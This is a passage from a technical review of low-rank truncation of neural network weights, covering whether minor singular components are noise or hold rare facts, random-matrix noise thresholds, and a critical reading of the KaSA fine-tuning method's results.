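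Bios Gender is harder to explain this way. Only "male" and "female" count as answers, so lowering the probability of "the" cannot change the outcome. Yet GPT-J gained more on this task than on any other, so the truncation must have changed the relative probabilities of the two labels. Perhaps the matrix had made one label more likely after the words "The person is", which would be a distributional association in a broader sense, but Chen and colleagues did not test this task.

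Outside research also gives some support for competition between answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge. This is closer to the clash Sharma and colleagues propose, although it does not show that the popular knowledge is in minor components.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports a result closer to that of Chen and colleagues, but from truncating the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights rather than the pretrained weights. The truncation preserved task accuracy and reduced the model's reliance on shortcuts, which are misleading cues in the training data. The deleted part was again not negligible, since keeping 90% of the energy required about 73 to 78% of the components.

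On balance, the learned common word is the better explanation for open-ended questions that a model must answer with its first token, because it has a worked-out mechanism and evidence from different stages of training. Neither explanation has been tested directly on tasks with fixed labels.

### Do minor components hold rare facts?

Wang and colleagues describe the minor components differently in their paper on KaSA, the fine-tuning method that deletes a few of them first. They write that small singular values indicate "noisy or long-tail knowledge", and they cite Sharma and colleagues among their sources. Sharma and colleagues found that deleting minor components made rare facts easier to retrieve. This supports "noisy" but, if anything, counts against "long-tail", because deletion should erase rare facts if the minor components stored them.

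It doesn't rule out the long-tail claim, however. Their best cut on CounterFact affects one late matrix, and rare facts could be in the minor components of other matrices. The full GPT-J also got most of the questions wrong, so any fact it had stored but could not produce might have been lost without lowering its score.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect rare facts among the smaller components. It treats a weight matrix as a sum of terms, one for each fact. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each term is a singular component, and a fact that training has reinforced less will have a smaller singular value. The paper also compares two optimizers, the procedures that update weights during training, and reports that Muon produced more even singular values than Adam and learned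 rare classes better. This fits the long-tail claim, but the paper does not test which facts disappear when components are deleted. A real matrix also has a few thousand components and probably has to store many more facts than that, in which case each fact cannot have its own component.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B into components and ordered them by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss responds when the weights change along a component, averaged over a large sample of text. After they deleted low-curvature components in three layers, the model kept 74 to 86% of its original accuracy on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and 93 to 99% when the prompt contained the relevant text. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of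 fact. It dropped by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries.

This is the erasure that the long-tail claim implies, but the components here were ordered by curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried ordinary truncation by singular value, which reduced exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.0% and raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.5. They did not break down its effect on facts by frequency. Singular values were also an unreliable guide to where memorized text is stored. In the last layer, the top 10% of singular components responded 26% more strongly to memorized text than to other text.

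The smallest components can be more useful than larger ones. In the MLP matrices examined in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values increased perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle of the range.

### A measurement that would settle it

Sharma and colleagues measured whether GPT-J could produce a fact when asked, but the long-tail claim is about whether the weights contain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test the two separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the text that originally preceded it. They count it as known only if the model can also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object.

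The difference between encoding and recall is large for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages in the sample and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the common ones. Truncation could therefore improve recall of some rare facts while erasing others, and an ordinary accuracy score would show only the net effect.

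To settle this, one could run both tests before and after truncation on an open model with public training data, such as OLMo-2 or Pythia, and group the facts by how often they occur in that data. The comparison should include LASER's severe cut to one late matrix, KaSA's removal of a few components, and a control that removes the same number of components at random. Facts gained and facts lost should be counted separately, and answers should be allowed several tokens so that an opening "the" does not count as an error.

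If minor components hold long-tail knowledge, deleting them should reduce the encoding of rare facts more than that of common facts, and by a wider margin than random removal would. If they mainly obstruct retrieval, encoding should stay about the same while recall of rare facts improves. Calderon and colleagues found much larger gaps in encoding between common and rare facts in small models than in frontier models, so a test of these predictions would have to cover several model sizes.

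## Choosing how many components to remove

If minor components are noise, each matrix should contain a definite number of them, which can be measured. Most methods instead delete a fixed small number of components, tune the fraction on labelled data, or keep a set share of the energy. A fourth rule, from random matrix theory, estimates how much noise a matrix contains and deletes every component whose singular value is below a calculated threshold.

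### Counts, fractions and energy shares

The simplest rule deletes the same small number of components from every matrix, starting with the smallest. KaSA, for example, deletes eight. This needs no data, and deleting so few components limits the damage. But it assumes that matrices of every size and type have the same number of useless components. Eight is 1% of the components in a matrix that has 768, but only 0.2% in one that has 4,096. If half of those 4,096 were noise, the rule would leave more than 99% of the noise components in place. It also removes the wrong components if the smallest ones are useful.

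The fraction of components to remove can be tuned on validation data instead of guessed. LASER does this for one matrix at a time, and Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) did it for whole networks in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, after shuffling some of the labels so that the networks had to memorize errors. Working from the last hidden layer back to the first, they removed each layer's components, smallest first, and kept the cutoff that scored best on 2,000 validation images. Together with a correction that shrinks the large singular values, this raised accuracy on 8,000 test images by up to 6%.

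The gain disappeared in networks deliberately trained for much too long. The proposed explanation is that noise and information had mixed in the same components. The gain also did not carry over to VGG19, a larger network pretrained on the million-image collection ImageNet, where the best filtering gained 0.3% on the validation images and nothing on the test images. That is six images out of 2,000, and trying many cuts will probably produce a gain that large by chance. Tuning the cut therefore requires enough labelled data to separate real gains from chance. The data must also resemble the model's later inputs, because tuning on common questions does not show how a cut affects rare ones.

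A cut-off based on a share of the energy, such as the one Ge and colleagues use, needs no labels. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, object that such cut-offs come from empirical observation and have no theory behind them. Such cut-offs also don't depend on where the energy comes from. In a large square matrix of random noise, the top 51% of the components hold 90% of the energy, so a 90% rule would keep about 510 noise components out of 1,000. If instead one component holds 90% of the energy, the rule deletes all the others, including any useful ones.

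### A matrix as signal plus noise

The threshold from random matrix theory starts with a model of the trained matrix,

W = S + N.

The signal S has low rank and contains what the network has learned. The noise N has independent random entries, each with mean zero and standard deviation s. Training usually begins from random weights, so some of that randomness plausibly remains in the trained weights.

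The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, describes how the singular values of N are distributed when the matrix is large. For an m × n matrix, practically all of them lie between s|√m − √n| and s(√m + √n). The upper limit is the noise edge. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with s = 0.01, it is

0.01 × (31.6 + 31.6) ≈ 0.63.

A signal component of strength θ does not appear in W at its true size, because the noise inflates it. In a square matrix with n rows, its singular value in W is about

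θ + ns²/θ, provided that θ is larger than s√n.

In the example, ns² is 0.1, so a signal of strength θ = 1 produces a singular value of 1.1. The condition requires θ to exceed about 0.32. A weaker signal produces no singular value above the edge, so the singular values look the same as they would without it. Truncating at the edge removes the weak signal along with the noise.

Noise also tilts a component's directions. In a square matrix, the squared cosine of the angle between the true direction and the one found in W is 1 − ns²/θ². It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a signal of strength 1 it is 0.9, but for a signal of strength 0.5 it is only 0.6, even though that signal's singular value in W is 0.70, which is above the edge.

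A component that clears the edge may therefore still be too distorted to keep. Gavish and Donoho worked out the best cut-off for this problem, which *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes as the threshold that minimizes the expected squared error between the recovered signal and the true one in very large matrices. For a square matrix it is (4/√3)s√n, or about 0.73 in the example. The signal of strength 0.5 shows why it is higher than the edge. Keeping the distorted component leaves a squared error of

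0.5² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.32,

while deleting it leaves 0.5² = 0.25. The two errors are equal for a signal of strength 0.55, which appears at 0.73. Both are errors in the weights, though, and a signal that is too distorted to improve the weights on average might still help with some predictions.

Suppose the example matrix contains three signals, with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The rules that need no labels then give very different cuts:

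| Rule | Components kept out of 1,000 | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete eight | 992 | All three signals and nearly all the noise |
| Keep 90% of the energy | about 510 | The two stronger signals and most of the noise |
| Noise edge (0.63) | 2 | The signals of strength 1 and 0.5 |
| Gavish–Donoho (0.73) | 1 | The signal of strength 1 |

### Estimating the noise level

In a real network the noise level is unknown, and the standard deviation of all the weights overstates it because the weights also contain signal. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared two ways to estimate it. Bulk eigenvalue matching leaves out the largest fifth and smallest fifth of the singular values and scales the Marchenko–Pastur distribution to fit the rest. Gaussian broadening smooths the whole histogram into a curve and fits the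 noise level to it. Nishikawa et al. also raise the edge slightly, because the largest noise singular value in a finite matrix fluctuates. In the 1,000 × 1,000 example, their settings would move the edge from 0.632 to 0.633.

Both estimates were tested on three image classifiers (a plain three-layer network, LeNet and AlexNet), trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The estimates mostly agreed. Of the 512 components in the plain network's second layer, one estimate kept 20 on MNIST and 95 on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 17 and 112. Truncating every layer of LeNet gave 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either estimate. An existing algorithm that learns each layer's rank reached 72.6% with much less compression.

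Nishikawa and colleagues judge a threshold by averaging the squared cosines of the components it keeps, giving more weight to large components. As they varied the number kept, this score correlated with test accuracy at between 0.85 and 0.93. Accuracy normally rises as the first few components are restored, so any other score that rises as they are restored would also correlate well with accuracy.

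Nobody knows the true signal in a trained matrix, so the cosines come from a formula that assumes the noise model. The formula is accurate to about 0.001 on artificial matrices with a known signal. On a trained network, the score can show which threshold is better if the noise model holds, but it can't be used to test that assumption.

One result suggests that the noise range sometimes contains more than noise. The plain network, trained on MNIST with large batches of 256 images, scored 98.2%. Removing the components inside the noise range apparently lowered this to 94.2%, more than tripling the errors, which should not happen if those components were pure noise.

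The same formulas can shrink inflated singular values back to their estimated true size, a correction that Staats and colleagues used. The version from Nishikawa and colleagues is the better one to implement, because the formula printed by Staats and colleagues lacks a factor of 1/√2 and would turn the example's 1.1 into 1.41 instead of 1. The omission is probably a misprint, since they describe the correction as a downward shift.

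### From small networks to vision transformers

Leonid Berlyand, Yitzchak Shmalo and their co-authors have tested the noise edge in a series of papers since 2023. In one of the first, from 2024, they truncated networks during training. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they fitted the Marchenko–Pastur distribution to each matrix, deleted a growing share of the components below the edge, and continued training. Accuracy rose from 70–85% to about 98.5% on MNIST, and from 65–70% to about 89% on Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

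The baselines were very weak, however. The plain network of Nishikawa and colleagues reached 98.4% on MNIST without truncation. The untruncated networks in the 2024 paper also did badly on their own training images, so the problem was failed optimization, not memorized noise. They may have failed because Berlyand and colleagues also applied ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, to the output scores. Training can't correct a score stuck at zero, and losing three of the ten digits this way would leave accuracy near 70%. Truncation evidently rescued these training runs, but that is weak evidence that it would help a network that has already trained well.

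Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, provided better baselines. Truncating them removed 30 to 47% of the parameters and slightly lowered accuracy on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Berlyand and colleagues also advise against removing every component below the edge, because this can leave a network unable to fit its data.

Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) next applied the method to pretrained vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, they report that removing small singular values "significantly degraded the network's performance", and they dropped this step from their method. Yet by their measure, about 89% of the singular values in ViT-Base lay below the noise edge on average.

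One study used a Marchenko–Pastur fit to decide how many individual small weights to set to zero in each layer. It also trimmed small entries from the singular vectors. Removing 30% of the weights lowered ViT-Base's ImageNet accuracy, originally 85.1%, by 1.1 points, and one epoch of fine-tuning reduced the drop to 0.6 points. ViT-Large lost 0.8 points and recovered them all after one epoch. With half its weights removed, ViT-Large reached 84.5% after twelve epochs, compared with 85.85% originally.

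*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, June 2026) directly compares three main ways of pruning ViT-Base, each with a short round of fine-tuning. The first removes the smallest weights. The second removes or thins out the part of each matrix below the noise edge. The third is a hybrid that removes the smallest weights at first, but at higher pruning levels removes too many and then restores the most useful ones. It uses the Marchenko–Pastur fit to set each layer's budget. The unpruned model scores 85.11%.

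| Weights removed | Smallest weights | Noise edge | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.16 | 85.14 | 85.17 |
| 30% | 84.46 | 84.55 | 84.64 |
| 50% | 81.67 | 82.57 | 83.37 |
| 70% | 67.44 | 71.53 | 78.01 |

The noise edge is useful here for compression. It makes almost no difference at 10%, but it beats removing the smallest weights by 0.9 points at 50% and by 4.1 points at 70%. The hybrid does even better. None of the methods improves the model noticeably, since the best score at any setting is 85.23%, 0.12 points above the original. Berlyand and colleagues call the direct cut too coarse for modern vision transformers and do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise.

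Their theory doesn't predict better answers either. It applies to networks trained with a penalty on large weights, as is common. If the removed part R is random and its effect on the outputs vanishes as the matrices grow, deleting it lowers the training loss by λ‖R‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖R‖ is the Frobenius norm. This reduction comes entirely from the penalty, because R no longer adds to the size of the weights. The prediction error stays essentially the same, so even when the noise model holds exactly, the theorem supports only the claim that deletion is harmless.

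### laserRMT and the missing comparison

Some builders of open language models adopted the noise edge soon after LASER appeared. Calculating the threshold leaves one cut to test per matrix, which reduces LASER's 392 candidates for GPT-J to 56. The builders of laserRMT, one such method, said in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Open Code* that they used the Marchenko–Pastur law to set the threshold for singular values and searched from the top layers downward.

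Eric Hartford and Fernando Fernandes Neto used the method in a 7-billion-parameter version of their Dolphin model. The model listing *dolphin 2.6 mistral 7b dpo laser* claims better results than earlier Dolphin versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. PromptLayer's *dolphin-2.6-mistral-7b-dpo-laser* credits the decomposition and noise reduction with improving the model's reasoning. Hartford and Fernandes Neto also worked with David Golchinfar to modify OpenChat, another open model. *QuixiAI/openchat-3.5-0106-laser* (2024) describes the result as an initial experiment.

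Comparing successive releases gives weak evidence because other things may have changed between them. A convincing test would compare the same model before and after truncation, and would include LASER's own search and a control that removes components at random.

The same developers' next method, *Spectrum* (Hartford, Atkins and colleagues, 2024), uses the threshold to choose which layers to fine-tune. For each layer, it divides the sum of the singular values above the threshold by the sum of those below it. It then fine-tunes the layers with the highest ratios, usually the top quarter or half, and freezes the rest. Because it deletes nothing, its good benchmark results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are evidence about choosing layers to train, not about truncation. The developers also warn that setting small singular values to zero can suppress factual knowledge.

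Spectrum's threshold may not be a noise edge. Hartford and colleagues leave out the factor for the matrix's size and replace the standard deviation with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of a set of values, but they don't specify which values. For a pure-noise version of the 1,000 × 1,000 example, the interquartile range of the weights gives a threshold of about 0.03, which would count about 95% of the noise components as signal. The interquartile range of the singular values gives about 0.55, much closer to the correct 0.63. Before reusing the method, it would be useful to run the code on a random matrix and see how many components it keeps.

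### Why trained matrices may not fit the noise model

The Marchenko–Pastur law in its usual form requires noise of equal variance across the matrix, as *The Dyson Equalizer* (2023) explains. Suppose 100 rows of the example matrix have noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 and the other 900 have 0.0033. The average variance is the same as before, so the calculated edge is still 0.63. But the 100 noisy rows on their own have singular values between about 0.65 and 1.25, and adding the other rows can only increase them. About 100 components of pure noise would therefore be mistaken for signal. *The Dyson Equalizer* proposes rescaling rows and columns to even out the noise before applying the law.

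The model also requires the signal to be concentrated in a few strong components. Eleven signals of strength 0.3 have about as much energy as one of strength 1, yet the threshold keeps the strong signal and deletes the eleven weak ones. Training might well spread knowledge across many weak components, particularly in a language model that has to store many facts.

A component can also look random and still affect the network's output. Staats and colleagues tested whether the entries of each singular vector could have come from a random matrix. In one layer of a network trained on correct labels, only about 14% of the components had vectors that differed detectably from random ones. But when they shuffled the labels, the networks stored the memorized errors mainly in components of intermediate size whose vectors still looked random. In one convolutional layer, a network trained on clean labels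 kept its training accuracy until about 90% of the components were removed, while one trained on random labels lost accuracy sharply after 30% were removed. Forgetting wrong labels improves an image classifier, but removing such components from a language model that stores rare facts in the same way would erase those facts.

The evidence in favor of the model also comes from networks that suit it. Nishikawa and colleagues chose three networks for which earlier tests had rejected a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning one with more very large singular values than the Marchenko–Pastur law allows. They note that larger networks often have heavy tails. They also trained only with plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas language models are generally trained with other optimizers, such as Adam. Berlyand and colleagues found that even within a single vision transformer, the error of the Marchenko–Pastur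 fit ranged from 1% in some layers to over 50% in others.

However, their theory predicts that, under a penalty on large weights, the random part of a matrix vanishes as training converges. If so, components that remain below the apparent edge in a fully converged network are not the leftover noise the theory describes. Large language models are usually not trained to convergence, so the prediction does not settle what their minor components contain.

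For transformers, there is more direct evidence against cutting at the upper edge. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found departures from the random-matrix prediction among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of the activations, the vectors that pass through the network. A threshold at the upper edge deletes everything below it, including these small components. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), which applies a noise edge to optimizer updates, cautions that the edge is not "a prescription to discard below-edge modes".

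### Weighting components by their inputs

That overlap with the activations is a reason to rank components by what they do to real inputs. Whitening, described earlier for a matrix with two components, does this in general. If C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x that a layer receives, the squared error in the layer's output is

E‖Wx − Ŵx‖² = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^½‖²,

where Ŵ is the truncated matrix and the norm on the right is the Frobenius norm. The best Ŵ of rank k comes from truncating WC^½ in the ordinary way and multiplying the result by C^−½. Dubovik and colleagues estimate C with a running update, so that memory use does not grow with the amount of data.

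Two compression methods for language models, ASVD and SVD-LLM, made this approach popular. ASVD scales each input by its typical size, while SVD-LLM also accounts for correlations between inputs. For example, if two inputs both have a typical size of 1 but are almost always equal, a component that responds to their difference contributes very little. Estimating that contribution correctly requires the full matrix C, because scaling by size alone ignores the correlation.

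Input weighting changes the order in which components are removed, but the user still has to decide how many to remove. An energy share is easier to interpret after whitening because it becomes a share of the layer's average squared output. The ordinary noise edge no longer applies, since multiplying by C^½ makes the noise correlated and its variances unequal. *ScreeNOT* (2020) provides an optimal threshold for correlated noise. *RMT-KD* (2025) avoids the problem by applying the Marchenko–Pastur law to the activation covariance instead of the weights, which identifies directions in which the data have structure rather than noise in the weights.

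The result also depends on the text used to estimate C. Dubovik and colleagues use the fine-tuning data, which may contain few of the inputs that the model's other knowledge depends on. Even with representative text, averaging gives more weight to common inputs. An input that is 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise has the same average square, 0.01, as an input that is always 0.1. If the rare input signals an unusual fact, deleting the component that responds to it will barely change the average output but may stop the model from producing that fact.

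## Truncating slightly and then fine-tuning: the KaSA method

KaSA (knowledge-aware singular-value adaptation) deletes a small, fixed number of components from each matrix it adapts and then fine-tunes the model. Wang and colleagues posted the method in December 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. Unlike LASER, KaSA includes training, so it is relevant to the third claim in the noise reading, that truncation helps later fine-tuning.

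### The update and its two penalties

Suppose a weight matrix W has p singular components. KaSA deletes the r smallest and freezes the sum of the others, Wₖ, where k = p − r. Wang and colleagues label the frozen part "world" and the deleted part "noise", so their notation already assumes the noise reading. Beside the frozen matrix, KaSA trains an update with three factors, and the layer computes with

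Wₖ + ηUΣVᵀ.

Here U and V are new matrices with r columns each, not the singular vectors of W. Σ is a diagonal matrix of r trainable numbers τ₁, …, τᵣ, and η is a scaling constant, equal to α/r as in LoRA. The τ's are the only parameters KaSA adds to LoRA, so for a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers and KaSA trains 12,296.

The three factors should resemble a singular value decomposition of the update. Wang and colleagues call the τ's "knowledge-aware" because training can raise or lower each one according to how much its direction helps with the task. To keep the factors close to this form, they minimize

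L = L₁ + βL₂ + γL₃,

where β and γ set the strength of two penalties:

- L₁ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the sum of −log P(correct token) over the training data.
- L₂ = τ₁² + … + τᵣ² keeps the update small.
- L₃ = ‖UᵀU − I‖ + ‖VᵀV − I‖, in Frobenius norms, pushes the columns of each matrix towards length one and right angles to one another.

If L₃ reaches zero, L₂ equals the squared Frobenius norm of UΣVᵀ and the largest |τⱼ| equals its spectral norm, so the τ's alone control the size of the update. This holds only approximately, because L₃ is a penalty, not a strict constraint. Training starts with U at zero and random values in V and Σ, so the model is initially identical to the truncated model, and the U term of L₃ starts at √8, or about 2.8. Unlike true singular values, the τ's can be negative.

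The argument for L₂ is weak. Wang and colleagues present it as a lower bound on the distance between the fully fine-tuned weights and the truncated ones, and propose to minimize it. But lowering this bound does not bring the two sets of weights closer. In practice, L₂ acts like ordinary weight decay that pulls towards the truncated model.

In these formulas, r is both the number of deleted components and the adapter rank, so the adapter has just enough rank to restore everything KaSA deleted. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues tuned the truncation count separately, between 1 and 128. However, the example command in their code repository has a setting for the adapter rank but none for the truncation count.

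### How small the cut is

KaSA deletes eight of the 768 components in a RoBERTa-base query matrix, or about 1%, but their share of the energy is far smaller. For reference, the following calculation uses a purely random square matrix rather than trained weights.

Let the matrix have N rows and N columns of independent entries with standard deviation s, and measure each singular value as x = σ/(s√N). For large N, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives x the density √(4 − x²)/π between 0 and 2. Near zero the density is 2/π, so the smallest fraction q of the components lies below x = πq/2. The average of x² over all components is 1, which makes the energy share of that smallest fraction approximately

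∫ x²(2/π) dx from 0 to πq/2 = π²q³/12.

With q = 8/768 = 1/96, the eight components hold 0.82/884,736 of the energy, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷.

The error relative to the whole matrix is the square root of that share, or about 0.1% in the Frobenius norm. Rounding weights to bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that Wang and colleagues used in their instruction-following runs, changes a matrix by roughly 0.15%. The two changes aren't equivalent, because rounding spreads its error over all directions and truncation concentrates it in eight. Still, they are similar in size, so anyone who wouldn't expect rounding to improve a model has reason to ask why truncation would.

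Trained matrices are not random, but the energy figure from *VeFA* limits how much more energy the cut can remove. If the smallest third of the components in RoBERTa-base, about 256, hold less than 1% of the energy, the smallest eight can hold at most 8/256 of that share, or about 0.03% of the total.

Deleting a fixed number of components removes very different shares of the energy from matrices of different shapes, even when they have the same number of components. The singular values of a square random matrix reach down to zero, while those of a rectangular one stay well above it. Deleting the 32 smallest components from a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix removes about 0.00004% of its energy. Deleting the same number from a random 14,336 × 4,096 matrix, the shape of an MLP input matrix in Llama 3 8B, removes about 0.18%, more than four thousand times as much.

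### Results on short language tasks

The main tests use GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks. Wang and colleagues used rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in all 12 layers of RoBERTa-base. The table gives accuracy, except for CoLA and STS-B, whose scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Validation examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | KaSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
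| SST-2 (sentiment) | 872 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 408 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | about 1,040 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question) | about 5,460 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 277 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | about 1,500 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Average | | 85.2 | 85.2 | 86.3 |

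Almost 90% of the average gain over LoRA comes from CoLA and RTE. On RTE, the gain is nine more correct answers. The average rises by a similar amount for two other models, from 87.8 to 89.0 for RoBERTa-large and from 87.4 to 88.7 for DeBERTaV3-base.

The CoLA score shows how much choosing the best epoch can raise these results. A training log in Wang and colleagues' repository reports a best score of 65.8 over 100 epochs, but the last epoch scored 62.6, below LoRA's reported 63.4. The log shows 33 batches of 32 sentences, which is consistent with the size of the validation set, so the same data was used to choose the epoch and compute the score. Choosing the best epoch is common on GLUE, and the comparison may be fair if the LoRA scores were selected the same way.

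The published scores also reflect selection of the best penalties. Wang and colleagues tried 22 combinations of β and γ on CoLA, and the scores ranged from 62.4 to 65.8, with an average of 64.4. Their main results report the highest score. They also report the highest score for the other two cases in this sweep, RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and DeBERTaV3-base on MRPC. Wang and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of penalties, but on SST-2 one combination scored 50.9%, about what guessing would give, while all the others scored above 95%. A user who cannot run such a sweep should expect a smaller gain than the published one.

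LoRA's rank-8 score on MRPC also varies, from 89.7 in the main results to 88.7 in a separate comparison of adapter ranks. That difference is as large as KaSA's lead on the task.

A comparison at rank 128 has a more serious problem. There KaSA averages 86.0 and LoRA only 79.4, but Wang and colleagues took the LoRA scores from the paper on another method, CorDA. Their own comparison of ranks includes LoRA at rank 128 on three of the six datasets, and it does far better there:

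| Dataset | LoRA, scores from the CorDA paper | LoRA, Wang and colleagues' runs | KaSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 54.2 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| MRPC | 82.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| RTE | 64.3 | 78.7 | 81.2 |

Substituting these three scores raises LoRA's average to 84.4 and cuts KaSA's lead from 6.6 points to 1.6.

### Results on larger models

The largest reported gains are on commonsense reasoning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 170,000 examples and tested them on eight multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks. On Llama 2, KaSA averaged 81.5 and LoRA averaged 77.6. On Llama 3, the averages were 84.6 for KaSA and 80.8 for LoRA, and the gain was largest on the harder set of ARC science questions, where KaSA scored 79.4 and LoRA scored 71.2.

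These tests are larger than those in GLUE, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the LoRA scores again come from another paper, the one on MiLoRA, a method that trains the minor components instead of deleting them. Wang and colleagues kept that paper's learning rate and number of epochs, which removes one source of unfairness. They still had to choose the strength of KaSA's own penalties, and they set β to 0.01 for Llama 2 and 0.0001 for Llama 3. Rerunning LoRA in the same code would help show whether the 3.8 points on Llama 3 come from the method.

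For instruction following, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on synthetic data from GPT-4o and had GPT-4o grade the answers out of ten. KaSA beat LoRA on all four models and all four kinds of task. On Llama 3 8B, for example, it scored 7.83 on summarization, compared with 7.20 for LoRA. Full fine-tuning scored higher than KaSA in 8 of the 16 comparisons, including all four for Mistral 7B, despite the abstract's claim that KaSA consistently outperforms it. On answering questions about a given text, Llama 3 8B scored 8.90 with full fine-tuning and 6.81 with KaSA. Each test set contains 60 to 100 prompts.

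KaSA made almost no difference when GPT-2 was fine-tuned to describe restaurants from structured data. It raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human-written descriptions, from 70.4 to 70.6 on GPT-2 Medium and from 70.4 to 70.5 on GPT-2 Large.

### The sweep of the truncation count

These comparisons concern KaSA as a whole. To see what truncation contributes, Wang and colleagues varied the number of deleted components in RoBERTa-base from 1 to 128, doubling it each time. On MRPC, CoLA and RTE, performance rose up to 8 deleted components and fell beyond that. They conclude that deleting the right number removes disruptive noise without losing too much useful knowledge.

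The sweep does not include zero, so it shows that deleting eight components works better than deleting one, but not that it works better than deleting none. In the random reference matrix, deleting eight components instead of one raises the share of energy removed from about two billionths to one millionth. So small a change seems unlikely to produce a visible improvement, particularly on RTE, where one question is worth 0.36 points. If Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and penalties with eight components deleted, that may also explain why eight came out best.

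Results decline when more than eight components are deleted, even though the smallest 128 hold only about 0.4% of the energy in the reference matrix, and less than 0.5% in RoBERTa-base by the same bound as before. If these components were noise, deleting them should do no harm. The adapter rank was apparently 8 throughout the sweep, so training could restore at most eight deleted components.

In KaSA's formulas, the truncation count equals the adapter rank, so the rank-128 runs should have deleted 128 components, a sixth of the total. They still averaged 86.0, barely below the 86.3 at rank 8. Perhaps the larger adapter restored what the task needed. That interpretation depends on whether the code sets the two numbers equal, and a larger adapter can also compensate for damage in other ways.

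### The ablation

An ablation removes or adds parts of a method to find out which ones matter. Wang and colleagues compared five variants, each of which adds one part to the variant before it:

1. LoRA alone
2. truncation and LoRA
3. truncation and the three-factor update UΣVᵀ
4. the same with the penalty L₂
5. the same with L₂ and L₃, which is full KaSA

Scores rose at every step on MRPC, CoLA and RTE, and also on the other three datasets. But every variant except plain LoRA includes truncation, so only the step from plain LoRA to LoRA with truncation isolates truncation's effect. Wang and colleagues plot that step in a bar chart but do not discuss its size.

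The KaSA paper reports that leaving out any one part lowers performance by 2.05 to 3.25%. The variants tested can't support this, since none of them removes only truncation from full KaSA. The lower figure equals KaSA's lead over LoRA on CoLA in the comparison of ranks (65.82 against 63.77), so the range is probably the gap between plain LoRA and the full method.

For CoLA, that lead can be roughly divided using the penalty sweep, which includes a run with both penalties at zero. That run corresponds to the third variant.

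| Variant on CoLA | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 63.8 | |
| Truncation and three-factor update, no penalties | 64.6 | 0.8 |
| Full KaSA, best penalties | 65.8 | 1.2 |

More than half of the gain comes from the tuned penalties. Truncation and the new form of update together account for the other 0.8 points, so truncation contributed less than 0.8 points if both helped, as the ablation suggests. This is only a rough upper bound because the scores come from separate sets of runs on one dataset.

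In another experiment, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing deletion by starting the update from the minor components instead of at zero. This restores what truncation removed but leaves it trainable. Starting from zero did better on all three datasets. This favors deletion, though the two runs also differ in the directions from which the adapter starts learning. A cleaner test would keep the zero start, the three-factor update and both penalties, but leave the frozen matrix untruncated.

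KaSA's gain may come from changing the size of the weight updates rather than from removing noise in the weights. In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that adapters initialized from singular components do better mainly because their weight updates are larger, not because the components carry knowledge. This finding does not cover KaSA directly, because KaSA normally starts from random directions. But Zhang and colleagues treat the learning rate, the scaling factor and the initialization as different ways to control the size of the update, and KaSA changes that size too, through the τ's and the penalty on them. A LoRA run with a better learning rate might recover some of the gain.

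### What the printed pseudocode deletes

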